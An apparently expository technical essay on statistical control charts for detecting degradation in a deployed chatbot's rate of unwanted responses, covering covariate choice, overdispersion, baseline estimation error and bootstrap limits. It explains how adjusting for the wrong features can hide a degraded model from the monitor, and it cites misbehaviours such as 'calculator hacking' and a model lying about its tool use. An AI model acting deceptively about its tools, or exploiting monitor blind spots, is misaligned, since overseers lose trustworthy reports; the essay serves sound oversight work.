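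Hospital statisticians have long faced the same problem. CMS advises developers of quality measures to use risk factors that are present at the start of care. In its example, adjusting for kidney failure is fair if the patient arrived with it, but not if poor hospital care caused it. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* tested models that use billing codes to mark the conditions patients already had when they arrived. The codes modestly improved predictions of death and readmission, so adjusting only for conditions present on arrival did not reduce accuracy in that study.

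Improving the fit is a poor reason to include a covariate. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* criticizes models that use cardiac arrest to predict death, since cardiac arrest practically defines the outcome. The equivalent for a chatbot would be whether the safety filter blocked the response. A regression with that covariate would predict the weekly count very well, so the chart would hardly ever raise an alarm.

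| Feature | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language, user group, product | Yes | The user's situation determines them |
| Type of opening prompt | Yes | The user writes it before the model answers |
| Type of later prompts | With care | Earlier answers influence what the user asks next |
| Tools offered | Depends on the question | The company may have added them |
| Tools called | No | The model chooses them |
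| Conversation length, retries | No | A worse model can increase both |
| Share of returning users | No | People may leave or stay because of the model |
| Model version, system prompt | No | They are part of what the chart is testing |

Among the features that pass this test, the most useful are those that predict unwanted responses and whose distribution also changes over time. A feature that predicts unwanted responses but hardly changes mainly makes the comparison more precise, and one that changes without predicting anything adds noise. Choosing variables fixed in advance is a good rule of thumb, but Cinelli and colleagues show that such a variable can occasionally introduce bias, when it shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome.

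Adjusting for calendar time needs particular care. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* compared a chart adjusted for patients' characteristics with one also adjusted for seasons and long-term trends. Across three surgical outcomes, the two charts produced 59 distinct signals in total and disagreed on 19 of them. The charts alone could not show which signals were right. For a chatbot, adjusting for the school term seems reasonable because it changes who is asking. Adjusting for a long-term trend would be a mistake, because a model that slowly got worse would produce such a trend and the adjustment would hide it.

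### How conversation length can hide a degradation

Suppose that, in the baseline period, 80 percent of the chatbot's responses come from short conversations, with 40 unwanted responses per 100,000, and 20 percent come from long ones, with 160. The total is 64, as before. Then an update makes the model ask needless questions. The same users bring the same requests, but long conversations now account for 40 percent of responses. If the rates for short and long conversations stay the same, the total is

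$$0.60 \times 40 + 0.40 \times 160 = 88$$

The system has become 37.5 percent worse on the same requests. A chart that adjusts for user group and prompt type has an expected rate of 64 and shows the whole increase. If the company also adjusts for conversation length, the expected rate rises to 88 and the ratio of observed to expected is 1.00.

The chart can even show an improvement after an update that did harm. Before the update, long conversations may have had a high rate partly because people with risky aims tend to persist. The update mostly prolongs the conversations of ordinary users, so suppose the rate for their newly long conversations rises from 40 to only 80. The overall rate then rises from 64 to 72. But the regression treats all long conversations alike and predicts 88. The ratio of observed to predicted is 0.82, which the chart shows as an 18 percent improvement.

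Epidemiologists know this reversal from the birth-weight paradox, which Cinelli and colleagues discuss. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked had a lower death rate than those whose mothers did not. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so a low-weight baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have another cause, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous. In the chatbot example, the faulty update corresponds to smoking and the users' risky aims to birth defects.

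The safest way to follow the rule in conversations with many turns is to classify the whole conversation by its opening message and settings. This loses information, since a chat that opens with homework may turn into role play. Classifying each message by its own content predicts better, but the model's earlier answers influence the covariate. Williams and colleagues had a related difficulty in their replay study. To measure the effect of changed traffic, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both the GPT-5.2 and the GPT-5.4 deployments. The largest difference for any behaviour was a factor of about 2.5. But those conversations included the earlier model's replies, so the factor may reflect changes in both what users wanted and how the previous turns had gone.

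### Tools offered and tools used

By this rule, the stratum "tasks in which the system uses tools" in the running example is badly defined, because it depends on whether the model decides to use tools. It should be "tasks that arrive with tools switched on".

Suppose the model calls a tool in half of those tasks, with 180 unwanted responses per 100,000 when it does and 20 when it doesn't, which gives the same average of 100 as before. An update then makes it call tools in three quarters of the tasks. The stratum's rate rises to 140, and the total rises from 64 to 72. If the company adjusts for tools called, the expected rate also rises to 72, and the chart shows no change. But calling a tool can itself be the misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 introduced what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its browser tool but acts as though it had looked something up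 online. For GPT-5.4 they measured it at 35 per 100,000 responses. A chart that adjusted for browser calls could hide much of it.

Whether to adjust for the tools offered is a harder question. Suppose the company gives a new browsing tool to half of general chat, and the rate there rises from 20 to 60. The total rate becomes

$$0.35 \times 20 + 0.35 \times 60 + 0.10 \times 300 + 0.20 \times 100 = 78$$

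Someone judging the model would treat the tool as a condition of the traffic, because the same model now has a riskier job. Someone judging the whole product would call the tool a cause of degradation, since the users and their requests are the same as before and the tool the company added caused 14 more unwanted responses per 100,000. Cinelli and colleagues similarly distinguish the total effect of a change from its direct effect with a mediator held constant.

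The choice of features determines whether the chart raises an alarm. The following table assumes a million graded responses a week, counts that vary only by chance, and control limits set three standard deviations from the expected count.

| Covariates | New tool (780 unwanted responses) | Existing tools called more often (720) |
|---|---|---|
| User group and prompt type | Expected 640, alarm | Expected 640, alarm |
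| The same, plus tools offered | Expected 780, no alarm | Expected 640, alarm |
| The same, plus tools called | Expected 780, no alarm | Expected 720, no alarm |

A company can draw both charts in the upper two rows. If only the chart that doesn't adjust for tool availability raises an alarm, the new tool is the likely reason. The chart in the last row doesn't seem useful as a test for degradation.

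To adjust for a new tool, the company needs to know the rate of 60 in advance, but the baseline period contains no data on it. The best source is a trial in which the company offers the tool to a random half of users and compares the two halves. If the company estimates the rate from the first weeks after the launch, anything that goes wrong in those weeks becomes part of the baseline. Letting users switch the tool on themselves can't replace a random trial, because people who want a browser probably have different tasks from other users.

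Retrieved documents raise the same question. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists them in one place as part of a request's context and in another as a mediator between the system's choices and the outcome. Either can be right, because a document that the user's employer supplied is a condition, while one that the company's own search component picked is part of the system. Frauen and colleagues also discuss routers, which send harder questions to a larger model and so can make that model look worse in a simple comparison of logged results. A chart for the larger model alone should therefore adjust for prompt difficulty. A chart for the whole product should not adjust for which model answered, since a bad router is one of the faults the chart is meant to detect.

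### How finely to divide the traffic

Adjusting for broad strata doesn't correct for changes in the mix within a stratum, such as a shift toward darker stories in role play. Suppose tame stories have a rate of 100 and dark ones a rate of 500. If the dark share grows from half to three quarters, the role-play rate rises from 300 to 400 even though neither type's rate has changed. Splitting role play into tame and dark strata would remove this false signal.

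But as strata get narrower, they soon contain too little data to estimate their rates well. Three user groups, five languages, four prompt types and two tool settings make 120 combinations. With 100,000 graded responses a week and an overall rate of 64 per 100,000, the average combination has about one unwanted response every two weeks. After a twelve-week baseline period it has about six, and the chance error in its estimated rate is around 40 percent, as large as the degradation in the running example. A regression that adds up separate effects for user group, language, prompt type and tools needs only 11 coefficients instead of 120 rates. But it assumes that, for example, role play adds the same risk in every language.

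Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, tested what division into subgroups does to the speed of detection. They simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and may schedule a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return and make a correct warning look wrong. Feng and colleagues considered three criteria for raising an alarm:

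- The model's predictions are right less often than a set threshold, on average over all patients.
- They are right less often than a threshold within some chosen subgroup.
- The predicted risks are too extreme, compared with what happens to patients, in any subgroup.

The comparison included six procedures, which applied each criterion either to ordinary records or to data in which chance helped decide who got a follow-up. It also included a naive version of the overall average that ignored the effect of the doctors' decisions. The relationship between patients and outcomes changed after 500 patients. There were twelve settings, which varied the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points), whether it affected patients with or without follow-up, and whether it applied to everyone, to a subgroup that the procedures monitored, or to a subgroup that only partly matched the monitored one.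 All the procedures had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

The naive procedure was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the doctors' reactions had made the model look worse before anything went wrong, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Of the procedures that allowed for the doctors' decisions, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the most powerful, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Checking averages within subgroups worked better than checking the overall average only in some settings, depending on how widespread the change was and whether a monitored subgroup contained it. Randomized data helped detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, who were less common in the ordinary records, and slowed it when the change affected other patients.

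The winning criterion is also the closest to a regression chart, since it adds up the differences between predicted risks and outcomes, patient by patient, for everyone and for a few subgroups. If anything, the comparison favored the other criteria, because Feng and colleagues set the limits in a way that made those criteria more sensitive than usual. The result supports computing an expected risk for each chatbot response and then adding up the differences for the total and a few large strata, but only by analogy. The hospital study was testing the predicted risks themselves, while a regression chart uses them as the standard of comparison. Returns to hospital are also far more common than 64 in 100,000. An alarm under this criterion may mean only that the predictions were wrong for some small group from the start.

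Later work has not settled which features to adjust for with language models. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) leaves both the causes of failures and generative AI to future research. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) questions the usual premise that models get worse because their data drift away from the training data, since most clinical tasks are probably outside a language model's training data anyway. It proposes organizing monitoring by capability instead of by task. For a safety chart, this might mean strata such as summarizing and translating instead of one stratum per customer. Frauen and colleagues propose a research agenda for causal methods but report no experiments. We found no comparison like that of Feng and colleagues for chatbot traffic.

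### Covariates that the company can't observe well

Some of the best covariates are private. A user's age or country may predict the rate, but OpenAI's researchers, for example, worked with conversations from which account identifiers had already been removed. A company can attach a broad label, such as "free user, Europe", before it deletes the identifiers. Finer labels make it easier to recognize a person from a rare combination, which is another reason to use few strata. Privacy choices also affect who is in the sample. If a new consent screen leads cautious users to opt out, the mix of graded traffic changes even if the mix of actual traffic stays the same.

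Adjusting for a sensitive feature can hide gaps between groups. If the chatbot's rate of bad behavior is three times as high in Hindi as in English, the regression treats the higher rate as expected for Hindi, and growth in Hindi traffic won't cause an alarm. CMS recommends reporting results separately by group where adjustment would hide such gaps. The company should do the same for languages and age groups, whichever features it includes in the regression.

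Prompt type usually comes from a classifier, which makes mistakes. Suppose it correctly labels 80 percent of role play and labels the rest as general chat, while labelling 5 percent of general chat as role play. At the baseline mix, the traffic labelled as role play then has a rate of 215 instead of 300, because some of it is harmless chat. When true role play doubles from 10 to 20 percent of traffic, the share labelled as role play rises only from 11.5 to 19 percent. The expected rate is then 78 and the observed rate is 92, so the chart shows an 18 percent degradation that never happened, which is enough to trigger a false alarm with a million responses.

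Cinelli and colleagues give the general principle, which is that controlling for an effect of a variable controls for the variable only partially. In this case, the share of the mix change that the regression removes is

$$(a - b)(u - w)$$

Here $a$ is the share of role play that the classifier labels correctly, and $b$ is the share of general chat that it labels as role play. In the baseline period, $u$ is the share of responses labelled as role play that really are role play, and $w$ is the share of responses labelled as general chat that are really role play. With $a = 0.80$, $b = 0.05$, $u = 0.70$ and $w = 0.03$, the result is 0.50, so a classifier that seems decent by ordinary standards leaves half of the mix change unadjusted.

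The error can also hide degradation. In the week with easier traffic and a system that is 40 percent worse, these labels raise the expected rate from 46 to 54. The observed rate of 64.4 is then only about 20 percent above the expected rate, so the chart shows about half of the actual degradation.

Much of this takes little work to correct. The grader flags about 70 responses a week out of 100,000, so people can check the prompt type of each one. They can also label a random sample of a few thousand prompts to estimate the classifier's error rates, which the company can use to correct the shares of the strata. Role play makes up a tenth of the traffic, so this correction is far more stable than the correction for grader errors on rare behaviours. The classifier should read only what the user wrote. If it also reads the model's answer and a degraded model turns innocent stories dark, the classifier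 will move those stories into a stratum where the expected rate of dark stories is higher.

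## Fitting the baseline and setting the alarm limits

To turn its past data into expected counts and limits, the company picks the baseline weeks, removes any that were not normal, fits the equation, checks the residuals, sets the limits, and tries them on weeks left out of the fit. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume below that the grader reads 200,000 responses a week and makes no mistakes. At the baseline rate of 64 per 100,000, it finds 128 unwanted responses in an average week.

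### Choosing and cleaning the baseline weeks

The baseline weeks should share one model version, one system prompt and one grader. Developers update their systems often, so this limits how far back the company can go. Twelve such weeks contain 1,536 unwanted responses, enough to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 2.6 percent of that rate if the counts vary only by chance. The company can estimate how much normal weeks differ from the average much less precisely, because it has only twelve weeks to compare.

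Some weeks don't belong in the baseline, such as one in which a bug made the grader skip long responses. But the company should remove a week only when it has found a cause, not because the count looks high. Suppose the counts follow a normal distribution and someone deletes every week more than two standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation of the remaining weeks is 12 percent too small, so limits meant to be three standard deviations from the average are only 2.64 true standard deviations away. A stable system then produces a false alarm about every 120 weeks instead of every 370.

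Another option is to keep the doubtful weeks and use estimates that a few extreme values can't move much. In their paper on *spcadjust*, their software package for setting control limits, Gandy and Kvaløy (2017) suggest using the median and median absolute deviation instead of the mean and standard deviation when past data may contain outliers.

### Limits around a straight line

Mandel's limits are parallel to the regression line, as if the user knew the line exactly. In fact the user estimates it from a limited number of periods, and an error in the slope matters more the further the current volume is from the baseline average. If the baseline has $m$ periods with volumes $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and average $\bar v$, the difference between a new period's hours and the fitted line has a standard deviation of

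$$s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(v-\bar v)^2}{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

Under the root, the 1 accounts for the ordinary scatter of a single period, $1/m$ for the error in the height of the line, and the last term for the error in its slope. Limits based on this formula are called *prediction limits*. Wade and Woodall proposed them for cause-selecting charts, which are related to Mandel's chart and compare the quality of what leaves a production step with the quality of what entered it.

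In the post office example, the limits were 240 hours from the line, which is three standard deviations if $s$ is 80. If the line came from twelve weeks whose mail volume averaged 500,000 pieces with a standard deviation of 50,000, the prediction limits are 250 hours from the line at a volume of 500,000 and 382 hours at 700,000. Because $s$ also comes from only twelve weeks, the multiplier should be closer to 4 than to 3.

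Centofanti (2025), in *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis*, describes the same correction for regression charts in which each measurement is a curve. The correction divides each residual by a standard deviation that grows as the covariates move away from their baseline values. Centofanti considers this particularly suitable when the baseline is small or the covariates have shifted, both of which are likely with a chatbot.

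A regression of the chatbot's weekly totals on the share of role play would have the same problem as the post office's. If that share averaged 10 percent over twelve weeks, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the slope of 2.8 would have a standard error of about 0.85 from chance alone. In a week with 20 percent role play, the expected count would be uncertain by about 17. Counting the unwanted responses in each stratum separately would reduce that uncertainty to about 5, because every unwanted role-play response in the baseline would then count directly toward the estimated role-play rate.

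### Expected counts in the running example

Let $n$ be the number of graded responses in a week, $p_i$ the share of stratum $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its baseline rate. The expected count is

$$E = n \sum_i p_i \lambda_i$$

If unwanted responses occur independently of one another, the weekly count has very nearly a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The limits are then

$$E \pm 3\sqrt{E}$$

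The alarm limits are 94 and 162 on a chart with a fixed centre line at 128. On the adjusted chart, the centre line and the distance between the limits both depend on the week's traffic.

| Week | Observed | Fixed limits | Expected | Adjusted limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 | 94 to 162 | 128 | 94 to 162 | No alarm |
| More role play | 184 | 94 to 162 | 184 | 143 to 225 | False alarm on the fixed chart only |
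| Easier traffic, worse system | 129 | 94 to 162 | 92 | 63 to 121 | Alarm on the adjusted chart only |

In the third week, the count is 37 higher than expected, or 3.8 standard deviations. With 100,000 responses, the same degradation left the count just inside the limits.

The square-root formula is less accurate for rare behaviours. A behaviour with a rate of 4 per 100,000 has an expected weekly count of 8. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never signal an improvement, and the upper limit is 16.5. A Poisson count with a mean of 8 reaches 17 or more in 0.37 percent of weeks, almost three times the rate of false alarms expected under a normal distribution. Taking the limit from the Poisson distribution itself is better, and would put the alarm at 19.

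### Poisson and logistic regression

With three strata, the company can estimate each rate separately. With the 120 combinations of user group, language, prompt type and tool setting from the previous section, it needs a regression. The usual choice for counts is Poisson regression, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the rate:

$$\log \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{language}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}} + \beta_{\text{tools}}$$

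The effects on the rate itself therefore multiply. If the rate in Hindi is three times the rate in English, the model predicts 60 in Hindi against 20 in English for general chat, and 900 against 300 for role play. An additive model fitted mostly to general chat would add about 40 for Hindi in both cases, which puts Hindi role play at 340. The baseline data can show which prediction is closer if they include enough Hindi role play.

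Logistic regression replaces the rate with the odds, $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, and is the standard choice when each response is a separate yes-or-no observation. For rare behaviours, the two models give nearly the same expected counts, because the odds and the rate are almost equal. At a rate of 300 per 100,000, they differ by 0.3 percent.

Whichever model the company uses, the company should predict the rate for each combination (or each response) and add up the predictions. Fitting the Poisson regression to weekly totals, with the strata's shares as covariates, is simpler but less accurate when the mix changes, because the overall rate is a linear function of the shares and this model treats it as exponential. A curve that matches the true line's height and slope at the baseline mix predicts 99 per 100,000 instead of 92 when role play has 20 percent of the traffic. At 30 percent it predicts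 154 instead of 120, which is enough to hide a 25 percent degradation completely.

Ordinary straight-line regression can be unsuitable for factory data for similar reasons. Hauck (1997), in *Extensions to Regression Adjustment Techniques in Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, studied a semiconductor process in which the resistivity of a layer depended on its thickness. Resistivity was skewed and unevenly spread, so limits that assumed constant, normal scatter did not suit it. Hauck tried a logarithmic transformation and then a generalized linear model, the family that includes Poisson and logistic regression, and found that prediction limits from the generalized linear model were a potential improvement.

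After fitting the model, the company can check it with the standardized residuals, $(O_t - E_t)/\sqrt{E_t}$, where $O_t$ is the observed count in week $t$. If the model is right and the counts vary only by chance, the residuals scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a plot of the residuals against the share of role play slopes upward, the model's role-play rate is too low or the new role play is riskier than the old. Computing the residuals within each stratum is also worthwhile, because a rate that is too high in one stratum can offset a rate that is too low in another, which hides both errors in the total until the mix changes.

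### When weeks vary more than chance allows

A standard deviation well above 1 indicates *overdispersion*, which is more variation than the Poisson distribution allows. Some overdispersion is likely in chatbot data, given how much OpenAI's production rates varied within a single deployment. It can change whether the chart raises an alarm. Suppose the variance is four times the Poisson value. In the week with easier traffic and a worse system, the standard deviation doubles from 9.6 to 19.2, so the excess of 37 is only 1.9 standard deviations. The adjusted limits are now 35 and 149, and the count of 129 raises no alarm. The limits on the fixed chart also widen, to 60 and 196, so the extra role play no longer raises a false alarm there. The two charts now agree in both weeks because their limits are too wide to detect much.

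Overdispersion has two main sources, and a larger sample helps with only one of them. Unwanted responses can come in clumps, for example when one user makes the same request many times. If they always come in groups of five and the sample includes whole groups, the variance is five times the Poisson value. A larger sample reduces the effect of these clumps relative to the total. Grading at most one response per user would remove them, but heavy users would then count for less.

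The other source is a cause that affects all the traffic in a week, such as a news event that makes people ask darker questions. If $c$ is the typical size of these movements as a fraction of the rate, then

$$\text{variance} = E + c^2E^2$$

A variance of four times the Poisson value at an expected count of 92 corresponds to a $c$ of 0.18. At that value, grading five times as many responses raises the third week's deviation only from 1.9 to 2.1 standard deviations, and no sample size can raise it above 2.2. The company would need either a covariate that explains the movements or evidence accumulated over several weeks. To find the source of the extra variation, it can randomly divide the users in each week's sample into two groups. If both groups tend to be above expectation in the same weeks, the variation is shared.

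The usual estimate of the inflation factor, for $m$ baseline weeks and $k$ fitted rates, is

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{(O_t-E_t)^2}{E_t}$$

Twelve weeks of data are not enough to estimate the dispersion factor well. With three fitted rates, an estimate of 4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.9 to 13. A year of data narrows the interval to between 2.8 and 6.2, but few companies leave a chatbot unchanged for that long.

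A bigger danger is that the estimate includes a real fault. Suppose the traffic mix was constant during the baseline, the counts varied only by chance, and nobody noticed that an update had made the system 40 percent worse for four of the twelve weeks. The fitted rates are then 13 percent too high, and the inflation factor is about 5.4 instead of 1. If the same fault returns in the week with easier traffic, the deviation is 1.0 standard deviations instead of 3.8, because the fitted baseline treats the fault as normal variation.

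Two methods can reduce the fault's effect on the variance estimate. The first estimates the variance from the differences between neighbouring weeks, since a fault that lasts four weeks affects only the differences at its start and end. In the example, if the four weeks fall in the middle of the baseline, this gives an inflation factor of about 2.7. The second uses the log of system changes to divide the baseline into stretches, allows each stretch its own average rate, and estimates the variation only within stretches. Neither method corrects the expected rate, so someone still has to find out why the four weeks were high.

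Even a correct estimate involves a judgment about what counts as normal. With $c$ at 0.18, the company accepts that the rate on comparable traffic can easily move by a fifth from one week to the next without prompting any action. A team that finds this unacceptable should look for the cause of the variation before widening the limits.

### When weeks resemble their neighbours

The formulas so far treat the weeks as independent. But a news event can influence conversations for a month, and a group of users who arrive with an unusual interest may stay. High residuals are then likely to follow one another, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. According to Hauck, it can dramatically increase false alarms on control charts.

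Residuals from neighbouring weeks are more alike than those from distant weeks. Suppose the correlation between consecutive weeks is 0.5. The variance estimated from the differences between neighbouring weeks is then half the true value, so limits meant to be at three standard deviations are actually at 2.1, and a false alarm occurs about once in 29 weeks. This makes for an awkward trade-off, because using those differences also protects the estimate against a fault in the baseline. Autocorrelation also makes the baseline less informative. Twelve weeks of such data give an estimate of the average about as precise as four independent weeks would.

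Autocorrelation is difficult to measure in a short baseline. With twelve weeks, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.29, so even a true value of 0.5 may be hard to distinguish from zero. Daily counts over the same period can help if the company adjusts for differences between weekdays and weekends.

If autocorrelation does appear, the company should first look for a missing covariate, such as the school calendar. A common remedy for what remains is to predict each week's residual from the last one and chart only the surprise:

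$$u_t = e_t - \rho\,e_{t-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is the ordinary residual and $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive weeks. The $u_t$ are roughly independent, so the usual limits apply to them. But after a lasting degradation, the full increase appears in $u_t$ only in the first week. From the second week on, the previous residual is high too, and with $\rho$ at 0.5 the subtraction removes half of the increase. For a safety metric it seems better to chart the ordinary residuals and set limits from their full variance, estimated over as long a period as possible. False alarms will then tend to cluster, but the chart will continue to show the full increase after a lasting degradation.

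### Errors in the baseline rates

Expected counts also contain errors because the baseline rates are estimates. If stratum $i$ had $B_i$ unwanted responses in the baseline period and has an expected count of $E_i$ this week, the variance of the difference between observed and expected counts is roughly

$$E + \sum_i \frac{E_i^2}{B_i}$$

This is the prediction variance for Mandel's line, adapted to counts, and it assumes Poisson variation in both periods. After twelve baseline weeks at the usual mix, the estimation errors add 11 to a variance of 128. In the week with more role play, they add 25 to a variance of 184, which widens that week's limits slightly, from 143–225 to 141–227.

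The result is very different if a stratum was tiny in the baseline. Suppose role play had only 0.5 percent of the traffic in those twelve weeks, and general chat made up the difference. At 300 per 100,000, the 12,000 graded role-play responses would contain 36 unwanted ones, a count with a relative error of about 17 percent. If role play then grows to 20 percent of the traffic, its expected count is 120 a week, with an uncertainty of 20, which is more than the chance variation of the entire weekly total (about 14). Combining the two gives limits of roughly 111 to 257.

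If the company ignored this and used 143 to 225, it could get a long series of false alarms. Thirty-six events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 210 to 415. If the true rate is 400, the weekly total averages 224, and nearly half of all weeks reach the upper limit. Unlike chance variation, an error in the estimated rate is the same every week, so more monitoring data doesn't average it out. A formula of this kind can't estimate a rate for a stratum that was absent from the baseline.

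In 2004, Shu, Tsung and Tsui studied the run lengths of regression charts with estimated parameters, about which little was then known. They looked at two designs. One applies Shewhart limits to the residuals, and the other charts an exponentially weighted moving average of the residuals, which gives recent periods the most weight. Later work has generally found that a chart's actual average run length can be far from the one the user planned for.

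Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, measured the effect of baseline estimation error using data on 6,994 British heart bypass patients, of whom 6.6 percent died within 30 days. Treating these patients as the whole population, they drew 1,000 baseline samples of 760 patients each, with about 50 deaths per sample. From each sample they estimated the patients' risks and set an alarm limit meant to give an average of one false alarm per 1,000 patients. The true average run length before a false alarm ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients. With 250 deaths per sample instead of 50, the standard deviation of this average fell from 132 to 57. The time to detect a doubling of the odds of death varied less, from 86 to 125 patients.

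These results depend on the number of bad outcomes rather than the number of patients. By this measure, the chatbot's 1,536 events are a good baseline for the overall metric, but a behaviour with a rate of 4 per 100,000 would have only 96 events in twelve weeks. Jones and Steiner also found that most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate rather than the risk adjustment, since much of it remained when they gave all patients the same risk. That conclusion probably doesn't apply to a chatbot, because the monitored patients in their simulations came from the same population as the baseline patients, so a rare group never became common. They also assumed that the risk model had the right form.

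*CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) concludes that making estimation error negligible would take "impractically large amounts" of baseline data. *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters* (2017) found that this error affects Shewhart charts more than charts that combine data from several periods.

### Bootstrap limits

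The alternative is to widen the limits enough to allow for the estimation error. The *bootstrap*, a method that uses simulated datasets to find out how much an estimate could have varied, can show how much is enough. Gandy and Kvaløy apply it to control charts in four steps:

1. Fit the baseline model to the real data.
2. Generate many imitation baselines of the same size, either from the fitted model or by drawing from the real observations with replacement.
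3. Refit the model to each imitation. Compare the limit that a user would set from it with the limit that the chart would need if the original fit were the truth.
4. Widen the real limit by enough to cover this gap in, say, 90 percent of the imitations.

The result is a guarantee about the user's own chart instead of an average over all users. With 250 baseline points from a normal distribution, the usual limit of three standard deviations should give an average run length of 370. In Gandy and Kvaløy's example, the user can be 90 percent confident only that it is at least 213. Raising the limit to 3.209 standard deviations raises that minimum to 370 at the same confidence level. On a weekly chart, 250 points would take almost five years to collect. Skewed data make the shortfall worse. With 100 points from a skewed distribution, limits meant to give a false alarm every 100 points on average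 guaranteed an average of only 35.

*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, an earlier paper by the same two statisticians, tested the method in simulations. Without the correction, a CUSUM chart with 50 baseline points and a planned run length of 100 had a true run length below 50 more than a fifth of the time. With the correction, the true run length was at least 100 in about 90 percent of cases, and the chart detected real changes only slightly more slowly. Results were similar for a linear regression with three covariates. The method also works with logistic and Poisson regression.

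More baseline data make the correction smaller. Gandy and Kvaløy's software raised the threshold from 2.75 to 3.14 for a CUSUM chart based on a regression with 500 observations. The same software raised it from 2.82 to 3.06 with 1,000 observations, in the worked example *CUSUM chart based on linear regression model*. These examples used only 50 to 100 imitation baselines, and real applications need more.

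Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, describe a related method from machine learning for detecting concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome. Their chart tracks the *score*, the direction in which each new observation would move the fitted coefficients. While the relationship holds, the scores average about zero. In a Poisson regression, the score is the observed count minus the expected count, multiplied by the covariates, so the method resembles a regression control chart.

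The previous version of the method fitted the model to one half of the old data and set the limit from the other. Wu and Apley use all the data for both. In an outer loop, they resample the baseline data and refit the model 100 times. In an inner loop, they simulate future data 200 times from the observations that each resample left out, about 37 percent of the total. They also correct for the uncertainty in the average of this small leftover sample, which would otherwise make the limits much too wide.

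Wu and Apley compared the bootstrap and split versions on simulated data from a straight line, with 2,000 training observations and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Over 50 repetitions with no change in the relationship, the bootstrap version stayed close to the target, while the split version's false alarm rate rose above 60 per 1,000. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the split version, because its designers meant it for larger samples or less strict targets. It needs at least 10,000 observations in the second half to set a limit this strict, which would take 192 years at one observation a week.

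Both methods generally treat observations as independent. If the company resampled individual responses, the imitation weeks would differ only by chance, and the limits wouldn't account for changes that affect a whole week's responses together. It should resample whole weeks, or blocks of several weeks if the residuals are autocorrelated. But resampling twelve weeks can't produce a kind of bad week that didn't occur among them. For Shewhart charts, which depend on rare extreme values, Gandy and Kvaløy recommend generating the imitations from a fitted distribution. For the chatbot, this could be the overdispersed count model. *On the Effect of Estimation Error for the Risk-Adjusted Charts*, by Ali, Altaf and colleagues, studies estimation error with one such model, the negative binomial, and with logistic regression.

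### Trying the limits on held-out weeks

Even good limits should be tested on weeks that were not used to set them. Centofanti had data from 144 past voyages of a ferry, and used 104 to fit the model and the other 40 to set the limits, because residuals from the data used in the fit tend to be too small. Forty voyages can reveal badly wrong limits, but they are too few to determine a limit that one voyage in 370 should cross.

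Likewise, if the chatbot company holds out eight weeks of data and sees no alarm, it has learned little, because even fairly poor limits would usually produce none. The standard deviation of the standardized residuals over those weeks is more informative. It should usually lie between 0.5 and 1.5 if the limits are right, and a higher value suggests that they are too narrow.

Holding out the weeks with the most role play shows whether rates from ordinary weeks can predict the unusual ones, as the chart will have to do. Holding out the last eight weeks would hardly test the adjustment, because their mix is probably nearly the same as in the weeks before them. The company can also add made-up failures to a held-out week, for example by counting 40 percent of the flagged responses in every stratum twice, and check whether an alarm follows. When it is satisfied with the results, it can refit the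 model to all the weeks and recompute the limits.

### Several related metrics

A company that follows OpenAI's list would have 20 charts, one for each unwanted behaviour. Hauck reproduces a calculation showing that false alarms become more frequent as charts are added. With 20 independent variables, each on its own chart with limits at three standard deviations, the first false alarm on any chart comes after about 20 periods on average, compared with 370 for a single chart. With 200 variables, the average falls to two periods.

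One response is to combine the metrics on a joint chart, which measures how unusual the whole set of values is. In *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, a joint chart of phosphate, dissolved oxygen and the regression residuals for acidity flagged fewer water samples than the ten flagged by checking each measure separately. A joint chart can also detect an unusual combination of values that are each within their own limits. But its alarm does not show which metric changed.

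Hawkins's regression-adjusted variables, the residuals of each metric after a regression on all the others, are an attempt to keep both the sensitivity and the diagnosis. They show whether a metric is high given what the others are doing. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the deviations of two metrics from their expected counts, each divided by its standard deviation, and let $r$ be the correlation between them in the baseline. The adjusted value of the first metric is

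$$\frac{z_1 - r\,z_2}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Suppose one metric measures how often the model lies about tools and another how often it fabricates facts, and their deviations have a correlation of 0.6 because some unmeasured feature of the traffic affects both. An update makes the model lie about tools more often, which raises the first metric by 2.6 standard deviations and leaves the second at its expected value. The increase is within the limits on the first metric's own chart. The adjusted value is 2.6 divided by 0.8, or 3.25, which triggers an alarm even if the company raises the limit to 3.2 to allow for having two charts. The usual joint statistic, Hotelling's $T^2$, is 10.6, below its limit of 11.8. Hauck cites Hawkins's explanation that $T^2$ is the best single test for a shift in an arbitrary direction, but not for a shift in only some of the variables.

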